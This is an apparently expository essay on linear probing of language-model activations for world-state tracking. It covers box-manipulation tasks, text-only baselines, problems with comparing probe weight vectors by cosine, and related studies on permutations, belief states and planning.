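Part of the negative score comes from comparing a linear probe with a more flexible floor classifier. When Garg made the floor linear too, it fell to 0.76 and the colour probe's score rose to −0.07. In a further test, one linear classifier received both the activations and the facts about placement. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for colour and +0.18 for ownership. The linear colour probe therefore reveals nothing about flips, whereas the ownership probe recovers most of what they contribute. A floor that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would be higher and reduce the 92%.

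### A floor for the three-way probe

Tang and colleagues do not report a text-only floor for their three-way probe, but it follows from the rules of their dataset. Let O be the words of the current phrase. Phrase-local labels record only what that phrase does, so its verb and names determine the label of every object-box pair. The floor and the ceiling are therefore both 1, and the normalized score is undefined (0 divided by 0). A linear classifier can work out the labels from which words the phrase contains and, for MOVE, which box number comes first. We would therefore expect high accuracy whether the model had recorded that the jar was in Box 2 and is now gone, or the activation at "2" merely retained the words "Remove", "jar" and "2".

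Better labels for REMOVE phrases would still not distinguish these possibilities in the original texts, because the program generates only valid operations. Whenever a text includes an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the jar is there, so the removal always succeeds.

The probe results still show that information from across the phrase comes together at one token, where later layers could use it. But a probe might get similar results from an untrained network, since Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks preserved neighbouring words well. Training the three-way probe on a copy of CodeLlama-13B with random weights would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on what the model learned.

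At the object token in MOVE, the best possible accuracy is about 5/6 (0.833) from the current phrase alone and 1 with the earlier text as well. Llama-3.1-70B's probe reaches 0.84 there, which gives a normalized score of (0.84 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or roughly 0.04.

Other published probes have the same problem. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. In the conversations they used, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had played users with those attributes, and Garg reached 92% to 98% accuracy from the wording alone. High probe accuracy on these conversations therefore doesn't establish that the model represents its users, though it may well do so.

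Testing on a different kind of text can make room for a probe to outperform a classifier that uses only wording. In the task of telling true statements from false ones, a wording classifier was 97% to 99% accurate on statements comparing two numbers. When Garg trained it on those comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%. Marks and Tegmark's probes, published in 2023, scored 97% on the same transfer.

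### When only the order of events decides

The login-system experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, posted to an online forum in August 2026, left room for a probe to beat a text-only baseline by comparing events in different orders. In the simulated system, three failed logins lock an account permanently, but the third produces the same error message as the first two. Logging out resets the count of failed logins. Writing before logging in breaks a rule, and a session that breaks a rule stays in that state. The experimenters ran about 4,000 sessions through the model and trained a linear probe to read which of six possible states the session was in after each event.

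The probe's overall accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the log. Since the events determine the state, the maximum possible accuracy is 100%, and the probe's accuracy is about halfway between the classifier's and that maximum.

Some collections of events lead to different states depending on their order. For example, a login followed by a logout ends differently from a logout followed by a login. In these cases, a method that ignores order can reach at most 60.4% accuracy, by choosing the state that most often results from each collection. The probe reaches 80.8%, again recovering about half of the headroom above that limit. This is better evidence of tracking than the three-way probe's accuracy, because a method that only knows which words are in the log could not match it.

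The experimenters also used the older controls. Probes on an untrained copy of the model scored much lower. A control task with arbitrary labels tied to the log's phrasing showed that probes on early layers were partly memorising sentence templates. The experimenters therefore reported results from layer 18, even though accuracy peaked at layer 4. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

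The probe almost completely failed to count to three. When the order of events mattered, it chose correctly between "two failures" and "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and stating the lockout rule in the prompt raised this only to 56%. An average over all sessions would have hidden this, because the probe's overall accuracy on "two failures" was 70%.

A wrong prediction could mean that the model had miscounted, or that the probe had found no count. To tell these apart, the experimenters trained two more probes on separate halves of the data and compared their predictions where the original probe had been wrong. If the model had stored a definite but wrong state, the two should usually have agreed. They agreed only 34% of the time, even though the original probe had been 79% to 93% confident in its wrong answers. The experimenters conclude that the model keeps no count, but linear probes could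 miss a count stored in a non-linear form.

### Box texts that would test for tracking

The original box texts cannot provide the same test, because the order of the phrases never affects the final contents. As long as every operation is valid, an unordered tally of the sentences is enough to determine whether an object is in a box, since that depends only on whether the object started there and how many times it arrived and left.

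If the texts can include impossible removals, the same sentences can produce different outcomes depending on their order. Suppose the hat starts in Box 3, and the text contains "Move the hat in Box 3 to Box 0" and "Remove the hat from Box 0". In that order, the hat ends up removed. In the opposite order, the removal fails because the hat isn't in Box 0 yet, and the hat ends up in Box 0. A classifier that ignores sentence order can be right about at most half of an evenly balanced set of such texts. The probe should read activations from a later phrase about another object, since the last words about the hat would otherwise reveal the answer.

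For this test and the ones below, the labels must describe the state of the world rather than the current phrase, and the probe's training data must include the new kinds of text. Training a probe only on valid removals doesn't require it to distinguish the word "Remove" from an actual removal, so its errors could come from its training rather than from the model.

The simplest test uses an impossible removal on its own. If the hat has only ever been in Box 3, the correct label for the hat and Box 0 after "Remove the hat from Box 0" is "does not exist". If the hat started in Box 0, the correct label after the same sentence is "removed". With equal numbers of each case, a classifier that sees only this sentence would score 0.5. If a probe on the activation at "0" scored 0.9, it would close 80% of the gap between 0.5 and a perfect score, which would show that the activation combines the sentence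 with earlier text. It would not show that the model follows a series of changes, because it is enough to know whether the hat and Box 0 have appeared together before. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the probe reads little more than the sentence itself.

Putting a removed object back tests whether a later change replaces an earlier one. Suppose the peach is removed from Box 1 and later put back. The verb in the PUT phrase already gives away the right label, so the probe has to read a later token, such as "4" in "Put the cup into Box 4". Half of the texts should leave out the peach's return, so that both "exists" and "removed" are possible. If the probe labels both kinds of text correctly, information about the latest change has reached that token. If it outputs "removed" for both, the activations may still encode the earlier removal despite the return. Random outputs would suggest that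 nothing about the peach is linearly readable at that token, though the model could still retrieve the information from earlier tokens when asked a question. Tang and colleagues wrote texts with impossible removals and returning objects, but used them to test the models' answers.

A long gap between a change and the token where the probe reads it would test how far the model carries the information. For example, the jar could leave Box 2, and ten operations on other objects could follow. None of those phrases names the jar, so a classifier that sees only the latest phrase can do no better than guess the more common label. Steady probe accuracy across the gap would suggest that the model carries the jar's state forward, while a sudden drop after the REMOVE phrase would suggest that the information stays where the text introduced it.

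The login experiment shows why results need to be reported separately for each label. The probe's accuracy on "two failures" fell from 82% immediately after a failed login to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns. Over a similar gap, its accuracy on "locked" rose from 59% to as much as 96%. This rise occurred because the probe drifted towards predicting "locked" whatever the true count, not because it became better at recognising locked accounts. In the box task, a similar drift towards "removed" would make the probe look more accurate on removed objects the longer they had been gone.

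## What the three states look like as directions

A probe with high accuracy can tell the three labels apart, but its accuracy doesn't show how the labels are related inside the model, so Tang and colleagues compared the weights of their trained probes. At each layer, the 700 box-token classifiers provide 700 weight vectors for each of "exists", "removed" and "does not exist".

### Angles and subspaces

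Their first measure was cosine similarity, which researchers also used to compare the Othello and Sudoku directions. Its formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u, which is the square root of u · u. For u = (3, 4), with length 5:

- v = (6, 8) gives 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, so the vectors point the same way.
- v = (−3, −4) gives −25 / (5 × 5) = −1, so they are antipodal, or exactly opposite.
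- v = (4, −3) gives 0, so they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

Two random vectors in 5,120 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine usually within about 0.03 of zero. Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions are therefore unlikely to do so by chance.

Tang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For each label, they kept enough of these directions, called components, to cover half the variation among its 700 vectors. The number kept shows how varied the vectors are.

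The components span a subspace, and projecting a vector onto that subspace keeps only the part of the vector that lies within it. The reconstructed-norm ratio is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole vector. For example, if the subspace is the horizontal axis, the vector (3, 4) projects to (3, 0), so the ratio is 3/5. A ratio near 1 means the subspace contains almost all of the vector.

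### Opposite, though the researchers expected them to be alike

Because an object has to exist before anyone can remove it, Tang and colleagues expected the "removed" vectors to be more like the "exists" vectors than the "does not exist" ones. They also expected the "does not exist" subspace to capture much of the other two labels' vectors, and those labels' subspaces to capture less of the "does not exist" vectors.

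In CodeLlama-13B, just before layer 5, the "exists" and "removed" vectors are nearly opposite, and "does not exist" is closer to orthogonal to both. At about the same depth, "removed" needs the fewest components and "does not exist" the most. The "exists" and "removed" vectors are also nearly opposite in Llama-3.1-70B. All these results come from the box token.

The first expectation was wrong by cosine similarity. The "exists" and "removed" vectors point in opposite directions, so "removed" is closer to "does not exist" than to "exists". A weaker version of it may still hold, because opposite vectors lie on the same line. One axis could distinguish putting an object in a box from taking it out, and another could show whether the phrase involves that object-box pair at all. "Exists" and "removed" would then differ on the first axis but agree on the second. This fits the phrase-local labels,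 under which "does not exist" only means that the phrase doesn't involve the pair.

Othello networks have a similar arrangement, with one axis for whether a square is empty and another for which player owns the disc. In *othello gpt 0*, Wong (2025) trained a small network on a six-by-six board and found that the probe directions for these two distinctions were nearly orthogonal.

In the box task, the axis between "exists" and "removed" might only distinguish the words "Put" and "Remove". MOVE phrases could test this, because one verb describes both taking an object out of one box and putting it into another. If a direction learned only from PUT and REMOVE phrases also separated the two box numbers in a MOVE phrase, it would encode more than the verb.

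### Which subspace contains "removed"

The paper's text places the "removed" vectors largely within a low-dimensional subspace of "does not exist", but the plot captions for both models describe it as a subspace of "exists".

The captions' version follows almost automatically from the cosines. If every "removed" vector were the exact negative of its "exists" vector, the two labels would have identical components, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative.

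The text's version is based on the finding that the "does not exist" subspace captures more of the "removed" vectors than the "removed" subspace captures of the "does not exist" vectors. But the "does not exist" subspace also has more components, so it would capture more of even a random vector. The ratio of projected length to full length is about √(k/n) for a random vector in n dimensions and a subspace with k components. With 5,120 dimensions, that is 0.10 for 50 components and 0.20 for 200. Using the same number of components for every label would remove this advantage.

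### One classifier, many sets of angles

Tang and colleagues do not discuss a more basic problem with comparing the weight vectors. The argument below is an inference from the mathematics of the probe.

Suppose we add the same vector c to all three weight vectors. Every label's score then rises by c · h, and the softmax cancels the change:

e^(s₁ + c·h) / (e^(s₁ + c·h) + e^(s₂ + c·h) + e^(s₃ + c·h)) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)).

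*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) makes the same point about the output layer of a language model. The angles between the classifier's weight vectors can change completely without changing its predictions for any activation. All four rows in the invented example below describe the same classifier. The first number stands for putting in or taking out, and the second for whether the phrase involves the pair.

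| Added to all three | Exists | Removed | Does not exist | Cosine: exists, removed | Cosine: does not exist with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.6 | undefined |
| (5, 0) | (6, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, −2) | 1 | 0.93 |
| (0, 0.67) | (1, 0.67) | (−1, 0.67) | (0, −1.33) | −0.38 | −0.55 |

The first row matches the pattern Tang and colleagues report, and the second matches the one they had expected. Each of the 700 classifiers could have a different shift, so the predictions don't determine the component counts or norm ratios either.

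*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a related problem in recommender systems. Some training methods let a researcher rescale the learned vectors without changing the model's predictions, and one choice of scale makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), argues that the problem disappears if the vectors have unit length during training. Rescaling a probe's weight vectors to unit length after training would not help, because the unknown shift has already changed their directions.

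### Whether training fixes the shift

Some training methods select one set of weights. *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression* (2013) proves that its penalty on large weights forces the vectors for the different classes to average to zero. Without the penalty, the solution is never unique.

Plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the three label vectors. For one example, the gradient for label k is (p_k − y_k)h, where h is the hidden activation, p_k is the predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The p's add up to 1 and so do the y's, so the three gradients add up to zero. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Neural Mechanics* as one of several conservation laws for neural networks.

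Tang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with no penalty, so neither result applies. Adam divides each weight's update by a measure of its recent gradients, so the three updates no longer need to cancel. On the first step, it moves nearly every weight up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, and three moves of equal size cannot add up to zero.

The effect can become large over a full training run. In small language models trained with standard Adam, the average of all the word vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical word vector (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025, *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*). With a version of Adam that scales all the vectors' updates alike, it was 1% to 3% as long. A three-label probe may behave differently from a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the probe's weight vectors need not sum to zero.

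### If the three vectors do sum to zero

Suppose the sum is close to zero anyway, perhaps because the weights started small and the shift stayed small. Then

w(does not exist) = −[w(exists) + w(removed)].

If the "exists" and "removed" vectors have the same length and point in exactly opposite directions, the right-hand side is zero. The "does not exist" vector then has no direction, so its angle to the other two is undefined.

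Suppose the "exists" and "removed" vectors are only nearly opposite, each with length 1, and let c now stand for the cosine between them. The "does not exist" vector then has length √(2 + 2c), and its cosine with each of the others is −√((1 + c)/2). For c = −0.98, the length is 0.2 and the cosine is −0.1. "Does not exist" would look nearly orthogonal to the other two because they are nearly opposite, so the near-orthogonality and the near-opposition would not be independent evidence.

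Small differences in length can also change the angle greatly. If "removed" is exactly opposite to "exists" but only 0.8 times as long, the leftover vector points in the same direction as "removed", so their cosine is 1 instead of 0.

A short leftover vector could also explain why "does not exist" needs the most components. Adding "exists" and "removed" cancels their opposing parts and leaves the parts specific to each pair, which may point in many different directions.

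In this case, the probe could read all three labels from a single axis, with no separate axis for whether the phrase involves the pair. A large positive value would mean "exists", a large negative value would mean "removed", and a value near zero would mean "does not exist", with the constants in b setting the boundaries. The published cosines fit both this arrangement and the two-axis one in the table, because cosine similarity ignores length.

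### Measures that a shift cannot change

Differences between weight vectors avoid the problem, because any vector added to all three cancels. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a mathematical study of when learned representations are unique, likewise treats the space spanned by these differences as what matters. Nanda did something similar for Othello-GPT, turning three directions per square into two contrasts. For the box task, the equivalents are

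- put in or taken out: w(exists) − w(removed)
- involved or not: w(does not exist) − ½[w(exists) + w(removed)].

In every row of the table, the two contrasts are (2, 0) and (0, −2), so they have equal lengths and a cosine of zero. In the zero-sum example with c = −0.98, the second contrast is 0.15 times as long as the first. Comparing the two lengths would therefore help show whether the probe uses one axis or two.

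The comparison should stay within a single classifier because the overall length of the weights depends partly on how long training lasted. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear probes perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested. In such cases, without a penalty on their size, the weights keep growing as training continues, so the study uses only their directions.

Even a contrast between weights may not point along the signal in the model. Suppose an activation is (signal + noise, noise). The best weights are (1, −1) because subtracting the second number removes the noise, even though that number contains no signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same problem in brain recordings, where decoders give weight to regions with no relevant activity because this cancels noise from elsewhere.

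The difference between the average activations for two labels would be (1, 0) in this example, which points along the signal. Logistic-regression probes and differences of means often give similar directions when the two classes are easy to separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine between the two directions was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases and 0.80 in the fourth, where the classes overlapped more.

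Comparing class means would also test more directly whether "exists" and "removed" are alike. If the average activations were (1, 2) for "exists", (−1, 2) for "removed" and (0, 0) for "does not exist", then "exists" and "removed" would have a cosine of 0.6 when measured from "does not exist". With suitable constants, the classifier in the table would label all three correctly, even though its weight vectors for "exists" and "removed" point in opposite directions in the first row. Some of the similarity would be trivial, however, because "Put the jar into Box 2" and "Remove the jar from Box 2" name the same object and box.

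To compare probes for different objects, a researcher could weight the cosine by how the activations vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, it ignores directions in which the activations never vary. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how well this measure predicts a probe's performance on another dataset. Across several models, layers and subjects, its R² was at least 0.93, while the R² for ordinary cosine similarity was as low as 0.06.

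The tests covered only two-way probes, and in simulations very unequal classes weakened the relationship. For the box task, the measure would suit the contrast between "exists" and "removed", on a sample with equal numbers of each. It should not be used to compare the three original weight vectors, because adding the same vector to all three would change the result.

The most direct check is to average the contrast over the training objects and test it on unseen objects, as with a shared probe. If the average still ranked placements of the unseen objects above removals, the model would be representing the difference in a similar way for different objects. The angles within each of the 700 separate classifiers cannot establish that similarity.

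## Testing whether the model keeps a running record of the world

A model could answer a question about Box 1 from a running record of all seven boxes, or it could gather the facts about Box 1 only once the question names it. These hypotheses differ on what a probe should be able to read before the question, and on what it should be able to read about boxes the question doesn't mention.

### What the last token contains

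The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model predicts its next word from the vector at "the". If the model keeps a picture of every box, that vector might contain it whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes there, each with one probe for every object:

- A global probe chooses among eight answers: one of the seven boxes, or nowhere.
- A local probe answers yes or no to whether the object is in the queried box.
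- A mention probe answers yes or no to whether the text has mentioned the object.

In the example from the first section, the correct answers for the clock are "Box 2", "no" and "yes". For the jar, they are "nowhere", "no" and "yes".

For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama-13B's global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer, compared with about 0.12 from guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 from guessing, and the mention probes were also accurate. The vector therefore encodes which objects have been mentioned, but apparently not which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

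The global probes' small lead over guessing may not come from the other boxes at all. About one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box. A probe that was right about 90% of those and guessed the rest would score

1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.12 ≈ 0.23.

The local score is also inflated. If six in seven of the mentioned objects are outside the queried box, always answering "no" would score about 0.86. Recall and precision are more convincing, because the local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box and 57% of their "yes" answers were correct, even though a box holds only one or two of the 100 objects on average.

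The global probes also had less to learn from. The researchers trained both kinds on about 5,000 texts, which seem to be about 700 stories with seven questions each. By a rough count from the dataset's settings, a given object is in a given box in only about ten of those stories, while the object's local probe gets about 65 positive examples. Ten stories are very few for a classifier with 5,120 inputs. A single probe shared by all objects, like the one for TextWorld, would be a fairer test of the first hypothesis.

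### Looking for the record earlier in the text

The record could also be stored at another token. Tang and colleagues probed the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, where a complete record of the boxes should be if the model keeps one, but the probes performed best at "the".

Another test uses the incremental probes, which read the box number in each operation phrase and, as noted earlier, have low recall and precision. If the model keeps a running record, these probes should detect both the peach and the watch after "Put the watch into Box 1". The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of local probes at two tokens of the question.

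| Model and token | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89 | 63 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85 | 51 | 15 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first and third rows, but the probes at the final token find twice as many of the objects and raise far fewer false alarms. The limited success at earlier tokens may also come from the current phrase. For example, a probe that detected only "watch" would find one of the two objects in Box 1 with no information about the peach.

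However, the incremental probes read only the last layer, because the probes at the final token had done best near the end of the network. The last layer may be the wrong place to look in the middle of a text, because at "1" it feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, which is usually a full stop. The three-way probe did best at around layers 5 to 10, so this test could have missed a record in the middle layers.

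The three-way probe retrained on cumulative labels also tests this idea. If the model carries removals forward, this probe should be able to detect them at the box number of a later phrase. Tang and colleagues scored it on all the object-box pairs mentioned in the text. Accuracy was close to the 0.33 expected from random guessing, so they conclude that remove tags do not accumulate from one phrase to the next.

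The retrained probe also got worse at the pair in the current phrase, even though that pair has the same label under both schemes and the original probe could read it from the same vectors. Part of the failure must therefore come from training the probe, perhaps because so many of the new labels had no readable signal behind them. The probe's failure to find older removals is thus only moderate evidence that the vectors don't encode them.

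### Replaying the operations in the layers

The model could still work through the changes in order at the final token, over successive layers. Box 1, for example, starts with the peach, then gains the watch, then the apple. If the model worked through these changes layer by layer, the first state (only the peach) would be most readable in early layers and the last (all three objects) in later ones.

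Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of yes-or-no probes for each of these prior states, using texts for which the model had answered correctly. The probes were less accurate for the earlier states than for the final one, and their accuracy for the earlier states did not peak in earlier layers. They should have some accuracy even if the model does not replay the operations, because a box's contents before and after an operation mostly overlap. The researchers conclude that both models combine the operations in parallel.

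For these texts, that is a perfectly good method, since an unordered tally of valid operations gives the right contents.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a change that is harder to tally. In their texts, for example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T, and then the items in Box S and Box R are swapped without being named. They asked the model what one box contains. They copied in activations from a text with a different correct answer, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon where the answer begins.

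If the full stop contained an updated record of the boxes, copying it should have shifted the answers about all three. Copying it affected only the box in the original question, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect for every box. The model seems to leave the sock linked to Box S and store a compact note of the swap. When asked about Box R, it looks up what Box S originally held.

The experiments covered four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the results held with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap. But a single relevant swap needs only one redirection. This strategy would take much more work for a long chain of swaps, and models might use a different one.

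### Models that compute every state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on such chains. Each input is a list of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model must output the current arrangement after each one. The result depends on the order of the rearrangements. For example, swapping the first two positions of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

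This Pythia model has 12 layers for 100 rearrangements, so, like Othello-GPT, it has too few layers to replay the moves one at a time. Li and colleagues found evidence for two shorter methods.

In the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into their net effect, then combines the results. This works because (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) gives the same arrangement as applying the four rearrangements one at a time. The next table shows which rearrangements the vector at the eighth rearrangement would cover.

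| After layer | Rearrangements combined at token 8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7–8 |
| 2 | 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–8 |

Layer ℓ can work out the arrangement for the first 2^ℓ tokens. In a list of 100 tokens, a probe for the current arrangement should therefore succeed at about 8% of tokens after layer 3, 32% after layer 5 and all of them after layer 7. Measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, and probes could read longer sequences in deeper layers.

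The parity-associative algorithm first rules out half of the possible arrangements by computing the parity of the whole list of rearrangements. This leaves 3 of 6 arrangements for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five. A rearrangement's parity is whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. The parity of the list depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains, regardless of their order, so a model can compute it in a few layers. The model then finds the right arrangement by combining neighbouring rearrangements as before.

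A linear probe for parity succeeds in the early layers of models that use the parity version of the associative algorithm, but in models that use the plain version, it fails at every layer or succeeds only at the last. The same probe can therefore give opposite results on two models that do equally well on lists of the training length. Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which version a model learned. Pre-trained Pythia models usually learned the plain version, which also tended to work better on longer lists, while Pythia models with random starting weights usually learned the parity version.

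Li and colleagues also patched activations, and the results matched those expected from the two algorithms. They describe such matches as necessary but not sufficient evidence, since the networks may do something more complicated. They found no sign of a step-by-step replay.

These models keep a running record in the sense that the current arrangement is eventually readable at every token. But they compute it by combining moves rather than by updating the arrangement at the previous token, so an intermediate vector contains the net effect of a recent run of moves, not an earlier arrangement. The prior-state test on boxes would miss a model that combined operations in pairs and then in fours, because that model would not show earlier states in earlier layers either. To detect it, a probe would have to look for the net effect of the last two or four operations on a box.

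Updating one step at a time is more practical if the network can pass its results forward. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that watches a ball change position through a series of swaps. Its fourth attention layer receives the latest swap, retrieves the ball's last position from memory, and computes the new position from both. Copying one game's memory into another game halfway through changed 98% of the later answers to match the first game's. Without recurrence, accuracy fell to chance.

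Extra internal steps before the answer can have a similar effect. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a small model that works through problems using a series of vectors instead of written words. On a two-step arithmetic task, a linear probe could read the intermediate result before the model produced its answer.

### Belief states in ordinary language models

All these models were trained specifically for the task. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a running state in six open models without training them further. They gave the models long strings of letters produced by hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose internal state cannot be observed directly.

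Suppose a machine has two modes. In mode A it prints F 90% of the time and Q otherwise, and in mode B the percentages are reversed. After each letter, it stays in its current mode with probability 0.9. A reader who sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each mode. These probabilities are called the belief state. If both modes are equally likely at first, seeing an F raises the probability of mode A to 0.9, and the possible switch then lowers it to 0.82. After the next letter and possible switch, it would be 0.88 if the letter was F or 0.37 if it was Q.

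In general, if η lists the probabilities of the hidden states and x is the latest letter, the update is

new η = ηT(x) / (sum of the numbers in ηT(x)).

T(x) is a table of the probabilities of printing x while going from each state to each other state. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest letter, and the best prediction of the next letter depends on the new belief.

The researchers used 40 such processes and strings of 20,000 letters. They waited until the models' predictions had settled, then trained linear probes on 1,000 positions in each string and tested them on 4,000 others. R² was high from the early-to-middle layers onwards, and at the best layer it was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and process. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among positions or replaced them with random ones, the probes almost completely failed.

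A probe could also succeed by reading the model's prediction of the next letter. In the two-mode machine, the probability of an F is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of mode A, so a linear probe can't distinguish the belief from the prediction. One of the four families of processes in the study has the same property. In the other three, the belief contains information that the next-letter probabilities don't, and the probes recovered some of it.

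The models have access to all the earlier letters, so they don't need to carry the belief from one letter to the next, though they may not use very many of those letters. On the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that used only the last 4 to 11 letters. Relying on recent letters would be weaker than remembering that a jar left Box 2 long ago. Still, the results show that off-the-shelf models can have a changing state available at each token even when the text never mentions it, at least after reading thousands of letters from the same process.

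### Why some tasks produce a running state

The cases differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Task | Each update names what it affects | Prediction needs the state throughout | Training on the task | State readable along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no | little sign of it |
| Swapped boxes | boxes only | no | no | little sign of it |
| Permutations | positions only | yes | yes | yes |
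| Othello-GPT | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden Markov processes | no | yes | no | yes |

Tang and colleagues suspect that naming is the main reason their result differs from the one on permutations. In the box task, the answer is always a word from the text, and each operation names the object it affects. A model can search for those words later instead of keeping track of each change. The results with swapped boxes suggest that this strategy doesn't require every update to name an object, since the swap sentence names none. But the model can still find the answer in the opening description.

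Training on the task cannot be the whole explanation either, because off-the-shelf models also have belief states. The login-system experiment supports this, since its probe recovered about half of the headroom from a model that had not been trained on those logs. The explanation that best fits the table is that a model tracks state when prediction requires it. The state of the Othello board is very useful for predicting every move, but a model can predict most of the words in "Put the watch into Box 1" without tracking what is in Box 1.

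*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested the role of need more directly. The model is given a description of a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement, and must write the moves an agent should make to reach that arrangement. With only examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B solved 2% to 3% of the tasks. Fine-tuning raised this to 88% and 92%, respectively.

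The researchers trained small non-linear probes on the final token's activation. They measured how far each probe's F1 score rose above a random baseline, as a percentage of the possible rise. Fine-tuning improved this score by about 40 to 70 points for facts that help choose the next moves, such as the agent's location and the direction of the next object. It improved the score by less than 5 points for facts about which container held each object.

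A probe could still read the objects' locations from the tokens that mentioned the objects, scoring 96%. Adding the final token's activation lowered the score to 93%. When the probe instead predicted whether an object was in the container next to the agent, adding the final token's activation raised the score from 42% to 92%. The model had apparently combined the objects' locations with the agent's and kept the useful result at the final token. Similarly, the box probes could read the queried box at the end, but not the others.

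Li and colleagues then changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact mattered to the goal, and the fine-tuned models began to encode it. This is better evidence that models encode what their goal requires than a comparison between Othello and boxes, which differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also point out that most of an Othello board can be worked out from the list of legal moves. A network trained to predict legal moves may therefore encode the board because that goal requires nearly all of it.

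However, the information a model needs for its task does not exactly predict what its activations encode. Even the fine-tuned planning models kept some trace of the containers' names, which they did not need. In 2026, an experimenter on an online forum tested the stricter claim that information is readable from a network's activations exactly when predicting the next token requires it. The experimenter published two predictions before training small transformers to test them, and both predictions failed.

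The first concerned paths through a maze. The next step depends on the current position and the goal, so the starting position should not have been readable late in the path. A non-linear probe identified it 20% of the time, compared with 5% in an untrained network, and this 15-point difference exceeded the experimenter's limit of 10. The second concerned the number of large responses so far in a web server's log. Under the rule, this count should have been unreadable, but the probe did 22 points better on the trained network than on the untrained one, even after a correction for position in the log. A distance in the maze that should have been readable under the rule was not.

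A probe that finds the start of a maze one time in five shows that the model holds some information about the start, but far from a reliable record. Whether a model needs information for its task may better predict whether it represents that information well than whether a probe can detect it at all. To test this directly with boxes, one could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same stories, asking one copy a question only at the end and the other questions about random boxes after every operation. If need is what matters, the global probes should do much better on the second copy, including at full stops before any question.

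### When the model has a representation but doesn't use it

A model may build a representation of a world from the text and still fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found this in open models that encoded new meanings defined in the prompt but had trouble applying them. The strongest closed models it tested were also unreliable at applying new meanings.

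*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the same tasks. Each position in a grid has a fruit, and the prompt lists the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring positions. The model has to infer the layout and name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Even after seeing a few such pairs from the grid, the models did not do well.

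The researchers then put complete examples before the problem. Each contained a walk, its pairs and the answer, with the fruits in different places. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, but a linear probe identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with no examples and with 32. The examples moved the layout into largely different directions in the activations, and removing it from those directions harmed the model's answers more than removing it did without examples.

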